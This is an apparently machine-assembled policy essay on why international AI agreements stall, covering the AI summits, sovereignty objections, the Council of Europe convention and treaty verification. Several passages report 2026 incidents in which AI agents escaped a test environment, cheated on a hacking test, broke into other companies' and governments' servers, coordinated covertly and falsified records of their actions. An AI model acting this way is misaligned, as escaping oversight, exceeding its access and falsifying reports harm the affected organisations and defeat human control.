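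Governments also disagree about how important AI is. Leicht's main evidence is their response to the US "diffusion framework", a plan to sort countries into three tiers and give only the first tier unlimited access to advanced American chips. He thinks governments that understood the stakes would have bargained hard over their tier, and he infers from their passivity that foreign ministries were barely aware of AI's importance. He overstates how passive they were. The European Commission publicly objected on the day Washington published the framework in January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main requirements took effect, so governments that had been passive lost little as a result.

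There is better evidence that countries worry about different things. The introduction to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, describes sharp differences between developed and developing countries over what makes AI dangerous. Governments that agree AI is important may still disagree about which rule to negotiate first.

Limited expertise makes this worse. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that the diplomats who would have to negotiate AI agreements remain largely unaware of the technology's implications, though it offers little separate evidence for this. Most leaders now mention AI in speeches at the UN, but a ministry can write such a speech without employing anyone who could negotiate a testing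 standard.

Even well-informed governments may wait for somebody else to lead. Game theorists call one version of this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any of 27 states could draft a proposal. Every state gains 5 points if at least one of them does, but each state that drafts loses 1 point. In the equilibrium where all states behave alike, each holds back with a probability of about 94%, and the chance that nobody drafts anything is about 19%. With only two states, that chance would be 4%. Adding supporters can therefore make it less likely that anyone drafts a proposal, unless they agree on who will write it.

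Finally, the technology can change while governments are negotiating. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on consumer products. Once AI became prominent, the law became a matter of economic policy and security, and ministers and heads of government took over from the technical advisers. They had little reason to respect compromises that others had made for other purposes, and the law nearly failed before it passed. The EU had permanent institutions to keep the negotiations going and could adopt the law by qualified majority. A new international negotiation might have neither advantage.

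### What the AI summits promised and what followed

The AI summits are a good place to look for default inaction because governments made promises there that they usually had no way to enforce.

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration promising to identify shared risks, study them together and meet again. Britain also led the group in launching a scientific report on advanced AI. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the report's short initial mandate was nearing its end by August 2024. The report could easily have lapsed then, but Britain kept providing a secretariat, Bengio stayed on as chair, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

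At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. Separately, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement about identifying thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. The signatories intended to develop proposals before the next summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement.

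France hosted that next summit in Paris in February 2025. According to EA Crux Project's online reference page *International AI Safety Summits*, 58 countries signed the final statement, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, safe and sustainable. The statement contains no risk thresholds.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 drew delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The summit's declaration initially had 88 endorsers, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) counts 89, including the United States and China.

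| Promise | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific report (Bletchley) | A named chair and a British-funded secretariat | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Company safety frameworks (Seoul) | Each company separately, by the Paris summit | Several large developers published one, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in February 2025 |
| Proposals for shared risk thresholds (Seoul) | 27 countries and the EU together | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
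| Platform for public-interest AI (Paris) | A new foundation, Current AI | Launched at the summit with $400 million in commitments |
| Platform for sharing tools and benchmarks (New Delhi) | Whoever volunteers | No government is obliged to contribute |

Most of the promises that led to something had a particular person or organisation responsible for them. Setting thresholds for when a model becomes too dangerous was the joint responsibility of 28 signatories, so any of them could have made a proposal but none had to. This looks like the volunteer's dilemma, and no published account describes a state vetoing the idea. But the task may have lacked an owner because it was difficult. Governments find it easier to assign easy tasks, and agreeing on thresholds is harder and more contentious than funding a report. The timing was also bad, because Donald Trump took office three weeks before the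 Paris summit, replacing the US administration that had supported the Seoul statement.

### Why the Paris refusals were opting out

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement, and their refusals were the most prominent news from the summit. But it is hard to blame them for the summit's weak result, because the other governments adopted the statement anyway. It had no minimum number of signatories, and neither country had a veto.

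Britain and the United States gave nearly opposite reasons for not signing the statement. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A stronger text on security might have won over Britain but could have made American agreement even less likely.

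The statement already lacked thresholds when the two countries declined to sign it, so their refusals can't explain why the thresholds are missing. Objecting to thresholds during the drafting would count as blocking, and either government might have done so, but its refusal to sign is no evidence that it did.

A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which suggests that it did not reject summit declarations in principle. The Indian text may have suited the Trump administration's priorities better, or may have committed its signatories to so little that the administration had no reason to refuse. Either way, the United States did not accept a binding rule on frontier AI.

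### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France chose AI Action Summit and India chose AI Impact Summit. The names reflect changes in the programmes. France divided its summit into five themes, including work, culture and public-interest AI, and put safety under "trust". At the summit, it also announced €109 billion in planned AI investment in France. According to IAPS, India's stated goal was to shift the global conversation towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth.

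The French and Indian choices were therefore deliberate, but that doesn't mean either host wanted to stop a safety rule. India had good reasons to discuss access to AI at the first summit in the Global South. Both countries had signed the Seoul statement on thresholds, and the safety report continued to appear before each summit. A host that wanted to end discussion of safety might have tried to end the report too, although this would have been difficult because Britain controlled the secretariat.

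The change across the series of summits looks more like drift. Leaders added innovation and inclusivity to safety at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, so the agenda began to widen before France took over. The summits had no charter to fix their subject and no permanent secretariat to bring unfinished business to the next host. Each host government could start with its own priorities without having to decide to drop the previous ones.

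Leicht describes this as the failure of Britain's attempt to create a permanent series of safety summits. He says other countries began to care about AI and stopped going along with Britain's focus on safety, until France removed that focus entirely. But the summits have survived. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that they have grown in scale and participation, and Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in June 2027. This growth may have contributed to the drift, because it is harder to keep 89 endorsers on a narrow subject than 29.

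French planning documents could still change this assessment. If they show that the organisers removed a government's draft on thresholds, the omission was a non-decision.

The AI100 project at Stanford University assesses the state of AI every five years and published its third report on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the report's main findings. The eleventh is that rules for AI are fragmented, and that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and agree on little about where it should go. This fits the record of the summits but doesn't explain why consensus is missing, since fragmentation could result from blocking, drift or real disagreement.

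Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, which relays a Japanese newspaper's account of the report, is harsher, saying that the talks "brought no progress" and that their declarations have neither legal force nor any effect on norms. The declarations do lack legal force, but saying the summits had no effect goes too far. Bletchley led to a continuing scientific assessment, and companies published safety frameworks after promising to do so in Seoul.

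### The argument that only a crisis will bring agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits won't solve the problem. They describe binding coordination on many aspects of AI governance as close to impossible under present conditions. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses, so it has little reason to accept international limits. China can't accept outside inspection of model weights and training, which verification would involve. Smaller powers want access to the technology more than they want rules. Regulators are also badly outspent. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026, compared with €1 billion for implementing and enforcing the EU's AI Act.

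Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could push governments to act by making inaction worse for them than cooperation. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and governments that normally obstruct agreements would find it harder to do so. Lasting results would depend on whether people saw the event as an international problem, whether some authority had the legitimacy to act, whether channels for cooperation already existed, and whether the main governments' incentives matched. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare treaty texts and emergency procedures in advance.

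Leicht similarly expects agreements to come after a shock, such as a major cyberattack, the spread of a dangerous system to rogue actors, an arms race that has become too expensive, or mass migration caused by economic disruption. Leaders would make narrow deals at emergency meetings. He recommends drafting short, modular proposals now, so that exhausted leaders could adopt some parts without accepting the rest.

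### How well the historical examples fit

Chernobyl is the strongest example of a crisis producing agreement quickly. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects, which supports the advice to prepare before a crisis. But a convention on preventing accidents at nuclear plants took until 1994, and it relies on national reports and peer review instead of penalties.

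The financial crisis of 2007–08 also fits fairly well. Governments created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 and agreed on the Basel III banking standards the following year. Both built on older bodies, and the board's decisions and the Basel standards become legally binding only when national authorities put them into law.

WannaCry, the ransomware attack of May 2017, is a much weaker example. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with strengthening national cyber agencies and helping to clarify norms for state behaviour, but a UN expert group on cybersecurity collapsed without agreement a month later. Wilkinson and colleagues present COVID-19 mainly as a warning, and the record supports this. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, and left an important annex on sharing pathogens for later.

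Leicht's examples support his claim about incentives better than his claim about crises. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came more than three years after the First World War ended. Leicht himself says the timing depended on money. Britain could no longer afford the naval race, and the United States had little need for more ships. His other main example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. The deal followed years of sanctions and negotiation, including about 20 months between the interim and final agreements, rather than an emergency summit. He also admits that its purpose was preventive.

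Choosing examples this way creates the problem that Dimitrov and colleagues identified. Crises that led to agreements are easy to remember, but a fair test would include those that did not. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 changed nuclear regulation in the United States but produced no international convention. A fair test would also include agreements that came before any disaster. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. That ban was unusually easy to agree on because few armed forces depended on such weapons. This supports the view that incentives matter most, and it shows that governments' incentives can align without a crisis.

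### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had ordered the attack, and the models were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

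*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), a Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, gives a more alarming account, in which about 1,200 agents found one another, took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, set up a message board to plan the attack, and then falsified records of what they had done. Trager adds that Anthropic, Google, Meta, the Chinese company Tencent and others have discovered their own agents hacking the companies that built them, other businesses, or governments. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for treaties on AI safety, but governments have mostly ignored them, and Trager sees little hope for a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now.

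In September, after the incidents, the Security Council held its briefing on the risks of advanced AI, and the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel. Both steps were narrow, as Leicht would predict, but officials may have been planning them regardless of the incidents. The G20's ministers endorsed principles that month that discourage new regulation, so the incidents didn't change every government's priorities.

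The attack on Hugging Face met few of the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues set out. Both companies are based in the United States, so Americans could treat the attack as a domestic security failure. No international body had the authority to investigate, and governments had no agreed procedure for responding. The damage was also small compared with that of a reactor explosion or a banking collapse.

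Defenders of the crisis argument can say that 2026 has not yet produced a real crisis, and they may be right, but they could say the same after any incident that doesn't lead to a treaty. The argument would be easier to test if they said in advance what would count as a crisis, such as an AI incident that killed people in several countries or shut down a major payment system. If such an event led to no new agreement, they would have to be less confident in the argument.

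Trager doesn't think governments have to wait for a crisis. He proposes a new international body to set AI standards, modelled partly on the boards that set standards in global finance, as a realistic short-term option. The comparison with finance gives the crisis argument some support, because central banks created the Basel Committee in 1974 after the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, disrupted international markets. Still, Washington and Beijing would have to concede much less to join a standards body than to sign a treaty that limits how fast they can develop AI.

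### Does "default inaction" hide responsibility?

The term "default inaction" can make a stall sound like nobody's fault, even when powerful states benefit from the absence of rules and could end it. These states don't need to veto an agreement because they can wait, and analysts who look only for objections will conclude that nobody stood in the way.

The objection is partly right. A stall can count as default inaction even if some state could and should have prevented it. Suppose one of the ten states in the joining game gained 20 from an agreement instead of 5. It could pay the full cost of six memberships, 12, and still come out 8 ahead. If it did nothing, the difficulty of coordinating would be a poor excuse, because it would have either overlooked an easy gain or overstated how much it valued the agreement.

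The United States can do more than any other country to change the prospects of a frontier AI agreement, because most of the relevant computing power is on its territory. An effective agreement would also need China to take part, but the United States could offer to open talks. It bears some responsibility for not doing so, even if it never set out to prevent them.

Whether Washington's inaction also counts as blocking depends on intent, which is easier to judge once somebody has made a request. If a group of governments formally asked Washington to negotiate common tests for frontier models, a refusal would be a decision analysts could examine. Agreeing and then sending nobody to the meetings would also be evidence. Without a request, analysts may have little to go on except motive.

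Governments can also use weak institutions to conceal inaction. In *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020), Dimitrov argues that states sometimes create bodies without the power to make policy, which give an impression of progress and relieve the pressure for real rules. The AI summits fit part of this description, because governments can publicly endorse a declaration without taking on new obligations. But the summits also produced a scientific report that warns of serious risks, which governments would have little reason to sponsor if they wanted to ease public concern.

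Less powerful states are also responsible for some of the inaction. Any of the Seoul signatories could have circulated a proposal on thresholds before Paris, and a rejection would at least have shown who opposed it. A middle power also wouldn't need American or Chinese consent to start drafting the emergency agreements that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend.

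## Sovereignty objections and what they protect

Governments that decline to negotiate AI rules often cite sovereignty, a state's right to govern itself without outside control. By this they may mean that they want to write their own rules, keep their security agencies' work secret, keep foreign inspectors out of their laboratories, or avoid depending on another country's technology. Each of these four aims conflicts with different parts of a treaty, so an objection to "global governance" is hard to interpret until the government says which parts it opposes.

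### Four claims under one word

| Claim | Provisions it opposes | Provisions it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to set one's own rules | An international regulator; detailed standards that override national law | Shared goals that each state pursues through its own law; duties to notify others of incidents |
| Secrecy in national security | Duties to report on military or intelligence systems | Rules for civilian AI; bans that each state enforces on its own agencies |
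| Protection from intrusive inspection | Foreign access to data centres, training records or model weights | Binding limits that others can check from outside, or with methods that hide sensitive details |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | Export controls; standards that favour one country's products | Most safety rules, if they leave access to the technology open |

Sovereignty objections do not rule out treaties in general. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, which arose after Germany refused a ship passage through the Kiel Canal, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding commitment. A government can still argue that a particular commitment gives up too much.

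A government can also hold one claim without the others. If it objects only to a regulator above its own, it could join a treaty that each member enforces at home. If it worries about suppliers, it may even want more international law, because a supplier's decisions affect its customers. Clément Delangue, who runs the American company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents. Comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express.

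### What the United States has rejected

Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, has given the main American speeches on the subject. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI", according to the UN summary *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes the phrase as "centralized control and global governance". Only the UN's wording leaves room for decentralised global governance.

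At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and complained that the UN's Global Dialogue and similar forums maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people, as New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports. These objections concern a country's freedom to set its own rules.

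In the same speech, Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology, called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country, and offered help through a programme that exports American AI. He also criticised the Biden administration's export rules for putting India in a "second tier", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. His definition of sovereignty protects a country's right to regulate AI at home without protecting its independence from suppliers. A country that takes his advice may get capable systems sooner, but it will depend on American companies and on export rules that Washington can change again.

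In September 2026 Kratsios returned to the Security Council for its meeting on frontier AI and repeated what Trump had told the General Assembly the day before, that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios said elected American representatives would regulate AI for Americans and other governments should do the same for their own people. He wanted the Council to share best practices that help countries build their own capacity.

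American officials have left some room for cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

### What China has asked for

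China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for much more international governance at the same Council meeting. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech, he wanted the UN to be the main channel, with a stronger voice for developing countries and a global framework that commands broad consensus. Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* reports that China's foreign ministry had already backed the UN's role a week earlier. At the 2025 debate, a Chinese vice-minister had also urged countries to reach a consensus on global AI governance.

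Fu's main sovereignty claim was that every country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, and accused "certain major Powers" of a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A rule against such practices would constrain China much less than the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

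China also wants to keep control of its own rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. Supporting the UN doesn't threaten China's control, because China can veto any Security Council resolution, and a framework that needs broad consensus is unlikely to include anything China strongly opposes.

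### What each would accept

The two governments' public statements are far apart on institutions, but they are equally vague about limits on their own companies.

| Provision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Global institutions | Rejects any with power to govern AI | Wants the UN at the centre, without saying what powers it should have |
| Limits on frontier developers | A matter for national law | Wants better regulation but names no international limit |
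| Cooperation on incidents and misuse | Possible on specific harms | Wants joint emergency response and action against terrorists and criminals who use AI |
| Military AI | Not a theme of these speeches | Humans should always make the final decision |
| Choice of supplier | Encourages countries to buy American | Wants countries free to choose, and opposes exclusive groups |

Neither government has named a binding rule on training or releasing frontier models that it would accept. Incidents are the easiest subject for them to agree on, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

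Other members of the Council also disagreed about where rules should come from. France's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to create a global governance mechanism. Russia said that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. Russia's position would let any government veto the dialogue or ignore it.

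### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, and they think of sovereignty differently. At the 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that Africa refuses to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the harm that a few powerful countries and companies can do, and Panama's called for international regulation of how developers build and deploy AI.

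For these governments, an international rule could increase their control over AI. They can't regulate how a foreign company trains a model, and refusing to buy the model doesn't protect them from it. The Center on International Cooperation reports that on the day of the Council's 2026 meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can investigate the intrusion, but it has little influence over how OpenAI tests its agents in the United States.

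Limits on training would place little direct burden on these countries because they do no frontier training, so their support for such limits is weak evidence of what they would give up for safety. Their support for a provision that made models or chips harder for them to get would be better evidence.

### How the exemptions entered the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI in general, shows how sovereignty claims can change an agreement without blocking it. Negotiators argued mainly about private companies and national security. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs both disputes from interviews with participants.

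The United States took part as an observer without a vote. It said from the start that it could accept binding rules only on the use of AI by public authorities and companies acting for them. Congress had not decided how to regulate private AI, and the Biden administration did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic law. The United States therefore wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover private companies only in countries that chose to include them. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a country opted out.

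The dispute deadlocked the talks in January 2024. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom joined the United States in threatening not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The threat worked because many voting members, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about broad participation than about a stronger treaty. They could have adopted the stronger version and let the United States opt out.

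Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach won, but the final wording goes slightly further. Every party must address the risks that private companies create, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's own principles or by "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), these other measures can be voluntary, and a party may not need new legislation. The Commission won the declaration requirement, so a government that does not apply the treaty's principles to companies has to tell the other parties what it will do instead.

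The positions were reversed on national security. The Commission's original proposal for the EU's AI Act exempted military uses but not national security as a whole. EU governments insisted on the wider exemption, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention. Their legal reason was that the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, according to a legal text reproduced on EU Monitor.

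American negotiators argued that the convention should cover national security. They expected it to become a global standard, and they thought an exemption would let governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, join without changing how they use AI. They conceded when the EU and other states insisted on the exemption. The side that had wanted stricter rules for companies therefore secured the convention's broadest protection for state secrecy.

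### What the convention leaves uncovered

The national security exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so it can cover a private company that builds a system for an intelligence agency. If the company also sells the system to hospitals, the convention still applies to that use. The convention also applies to ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake. A separate exemption excludes national defence from the convention entirely.

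Research and development are exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This condition could matter for frontier AI, since one of the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 was unreleased. A test of hacking ability that might reach servers holding personal data could fall outside the exemption, although the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation. Even then, a country that had chosen "other appropriate measures" might comply through voluntary agreements with its developers, which the United States already has.

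The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called the separate treatment of private companies "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the convention to them in full. The loophole is large for frontier AI because private companies, most of them American, train nearly all the leading models.

The convention is still not in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed but not ratified.

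Four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU counts towards the total of five but is not a member of the Council. Its 27 countries are members, but the EU signed for them as a single party and none has signed separately. The three will therefore probably have to come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

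Objections to the convention's text don't seem to explain the delay. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies, the strictest option, yet it has not ratified. Ukraine chose to take other measures instead and hasn't ratified either. These governments may be waiting for domestic AI laws or for one another, and a state that wanted the convention to fail would not have had to do anything.

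### What inspectors would need to see

The convention relies on its parties' own reports, so nobody had to argue about foreign inspectors. An agreement to limit frontier AI would probably need stronger verification, because a state that kept to a limit while its rival cheated could fall behind. Inspectors need to see different things depending on the rule they are checking.

Inspectors checking a limit on the size of training runs would start with chips. A run of 10²⁷ calculations would occupy about 290,000 chips for 100 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A run that size is hard to hide because it needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity. But the same chips are also used to answer users' questions, so inspectors would need records of how the chips had been used.

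To check a limit on what a model can do, inspectors would have to test the model itself. They might also want access to its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. A ban on a particular use is even harder to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Governments could accept such a ban more easily than a limit on training, but inspectors couldn't watch everything people ask a model to do, so they would have to check whether developers had working safeguards.

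States have good reasons to resist inspections. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, without paying for the research or computing power used to train it. Training records can reveal a company's methods and data. A data centre may also process intelligence material for its own government, so inspecting a commercial site could expose state secrets. Inspectors who may visit only the sites a state declares could miss a secret one, but a right to visit any suspicious site could bring them to a military base.

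### Less intrusive checks and exit terms

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are designed to give inspectors the facts they need without revealing the secrets around them. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could retrieve it later. The developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced each snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large unregistered stock.

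A cryptographic hash can help protect the weights. It is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, but nobody can recover the contents from it. An inspector could record the hash of a model tested at a secure site, then check that the model in use has the same hash. The weights would never have to leave the developer's control.

Inspectors can also check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a secret run uses 1% of a country's registered chips. If inspectors check the records of 300 chips chosen at random, they have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing the run. If the run uses only 0.1% of the chips, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same result. The total number of chips barely affects these sample sizes, but the method fails if the run uses unregistered chips.

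*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) adds methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, such as satellite images, monitoring of energy use, customs data and whistleblowers. These methods would intrude least, but they are better at finding a large data centre than at showing what it is doing. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Auditors from outside government could make inspection easier to accept, although a rival state would still have to trust them.

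Technical methods can also raise suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors". A monitoring system that ran on American chips would face the same suspicion unless Chinese engineers could check how it worked.

Exit terms deal with a different fear, that a state will be stuck with a limit after circumstances change. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party withdraw with 90 days' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. An AI agreement could copy this, but 90 days is slightly shorter than the training run in the example above. The other parties would probably want inspections to continue throughout the notice period, so that the departing state couldn't use that time to get a head start.

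An agreement could also expire after a few years unless its members renewed it. This would reassure governments that don't know how AI will develop, and it would let negotiators adjust a limit on computing power as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. But the agreement could then lapse without any member withdrawing.

### Does the state accept similar intrusion elsewhere?

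A government's claim that no foreign inspector may enter its territory is less believable if it already admits inspectors for another purpose. The United States and China have both belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants in both countries. Any member can also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it can cover equipment, log off computers, and limit what the inspectors may analyse.

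The United States accepted this with reservations. Its implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate gave its approval only on the condition that no samples be sent abroad for analysis. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work. Having accepted some inspections, the United States can't claim that they are always unacceptable, but its concern for commercial and security secrets is long-standing. AI weights are easier to steal than a chemical plant's process, so the same concern could lead it, in good faith, to refuse more inspections.

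The Trump administration does not object to every form of international verification. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He did not say whether American laboratories would have to admit foreign inspectors. If they did, his administration would find it hard to argue that inspecting American AI companies violates sovereignty in principle.

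China's record is shorter. It accepts chemical inspections but has never agreed to mutual nuclear inspections like those the United States and Russia carried out for decades. It has argued that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and a state with fewer weapons may have more to lose by revealing where they are. The same reasoning could apply to AI, where China has much less computing power than the United States. Wilkinson and colleagues think China can't accept outside inspection of model weights, but Fu neither accepted nor rejected inspections in the speech. There is too little evidence to say whether China would treat AI inspections more like chemical inspections or nuclear ones.

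### Does the objection end when the text meets it?

The Council of Europe convention is the best evidence on the United States. American negotiators objected to binding rules on private companies and got a text that let each country choose. The United States signed it on the first day, even though it had lost the argument over national security. This is consistent with the Biden administration bargaining sincerely for terms it could accept at home, but its successor has not ratified the treaty.

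The Trump administration says it objects to bureaucracies and centralised control, but its record only partly fits that explanation. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration and the G20's Carolina Principles, which create neither. But it also voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, and Kratsios criticised the Global Dialogue, although neither body can make rules. The administration evidently also dislikes international attention to AI risk, even when it leads to no control.

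Speaking for the United States, Kratsios told the Council in 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", and weak institutions do sometimes gain powers later. If that is the real concern, a text that ruled out any expansion without each member's consent should satisfy it. No government appears to have offered the United States such a text on frontier AI, so its objection to a binding agreement without a central regulator remains untested.

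China has faced even fewer tests. Its absence from the Council of Europe convention proves little. China did not take part in the negotiations, and countries outside the Council that did not take part can join only by invitation after the convention takes effect. China signed the Bletchley declaration and endorsed the one in New Delhi, but neither limits its developers. Its new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, could provide better evidence if members propose obligations that apply to Chinese companies.

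China's support for the UN would be more credible if it accepted a UN rule that put it at some disadvantage. One possibility is Yoshua Bengio's suggestion to the Security Council of a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. This would not require a global regulator or access to model weights, and every country could still choose its suppliers. But China would have to tell other governments when its companies' models had done something dangerous.

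## Domestic constraints: which stalls they explain

A government may turn down an AI agreement because its own legislature, ministries or voters would reject it. Diplomats like this explanation because it lets them refuse a proposal without criticising it. To judge whether the explanation is true, an analyst needs to know which agreements could have won approval at home and whether the country's leader wanted any of them.

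### Negotiating at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) compares international negotiation to a game at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one and faces legislators, government agencies and interest groups from home at the other, and a deal has to succeed at both. Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision, formal or informal, that is needed to carry out a deal. For example, ratification can fail without a vote if a government promises austerity to its lenders and the unions refuse to cooperate.

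Two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. A legislature can't amend the deal without reopening talks with the other side, so it must choose between the deal and no deal. It accepts fewer deals when having no deal would do the country little harm. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have smaller win-sets.

He also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but prefers not to. In involuntary defection, a leader can't deliver because the agreement fails to win approval at home. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress never approved the change. The same distinction applies to governments that refuse to negotiate, since a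 leader who expects to lose the vote at home may end the talks early.

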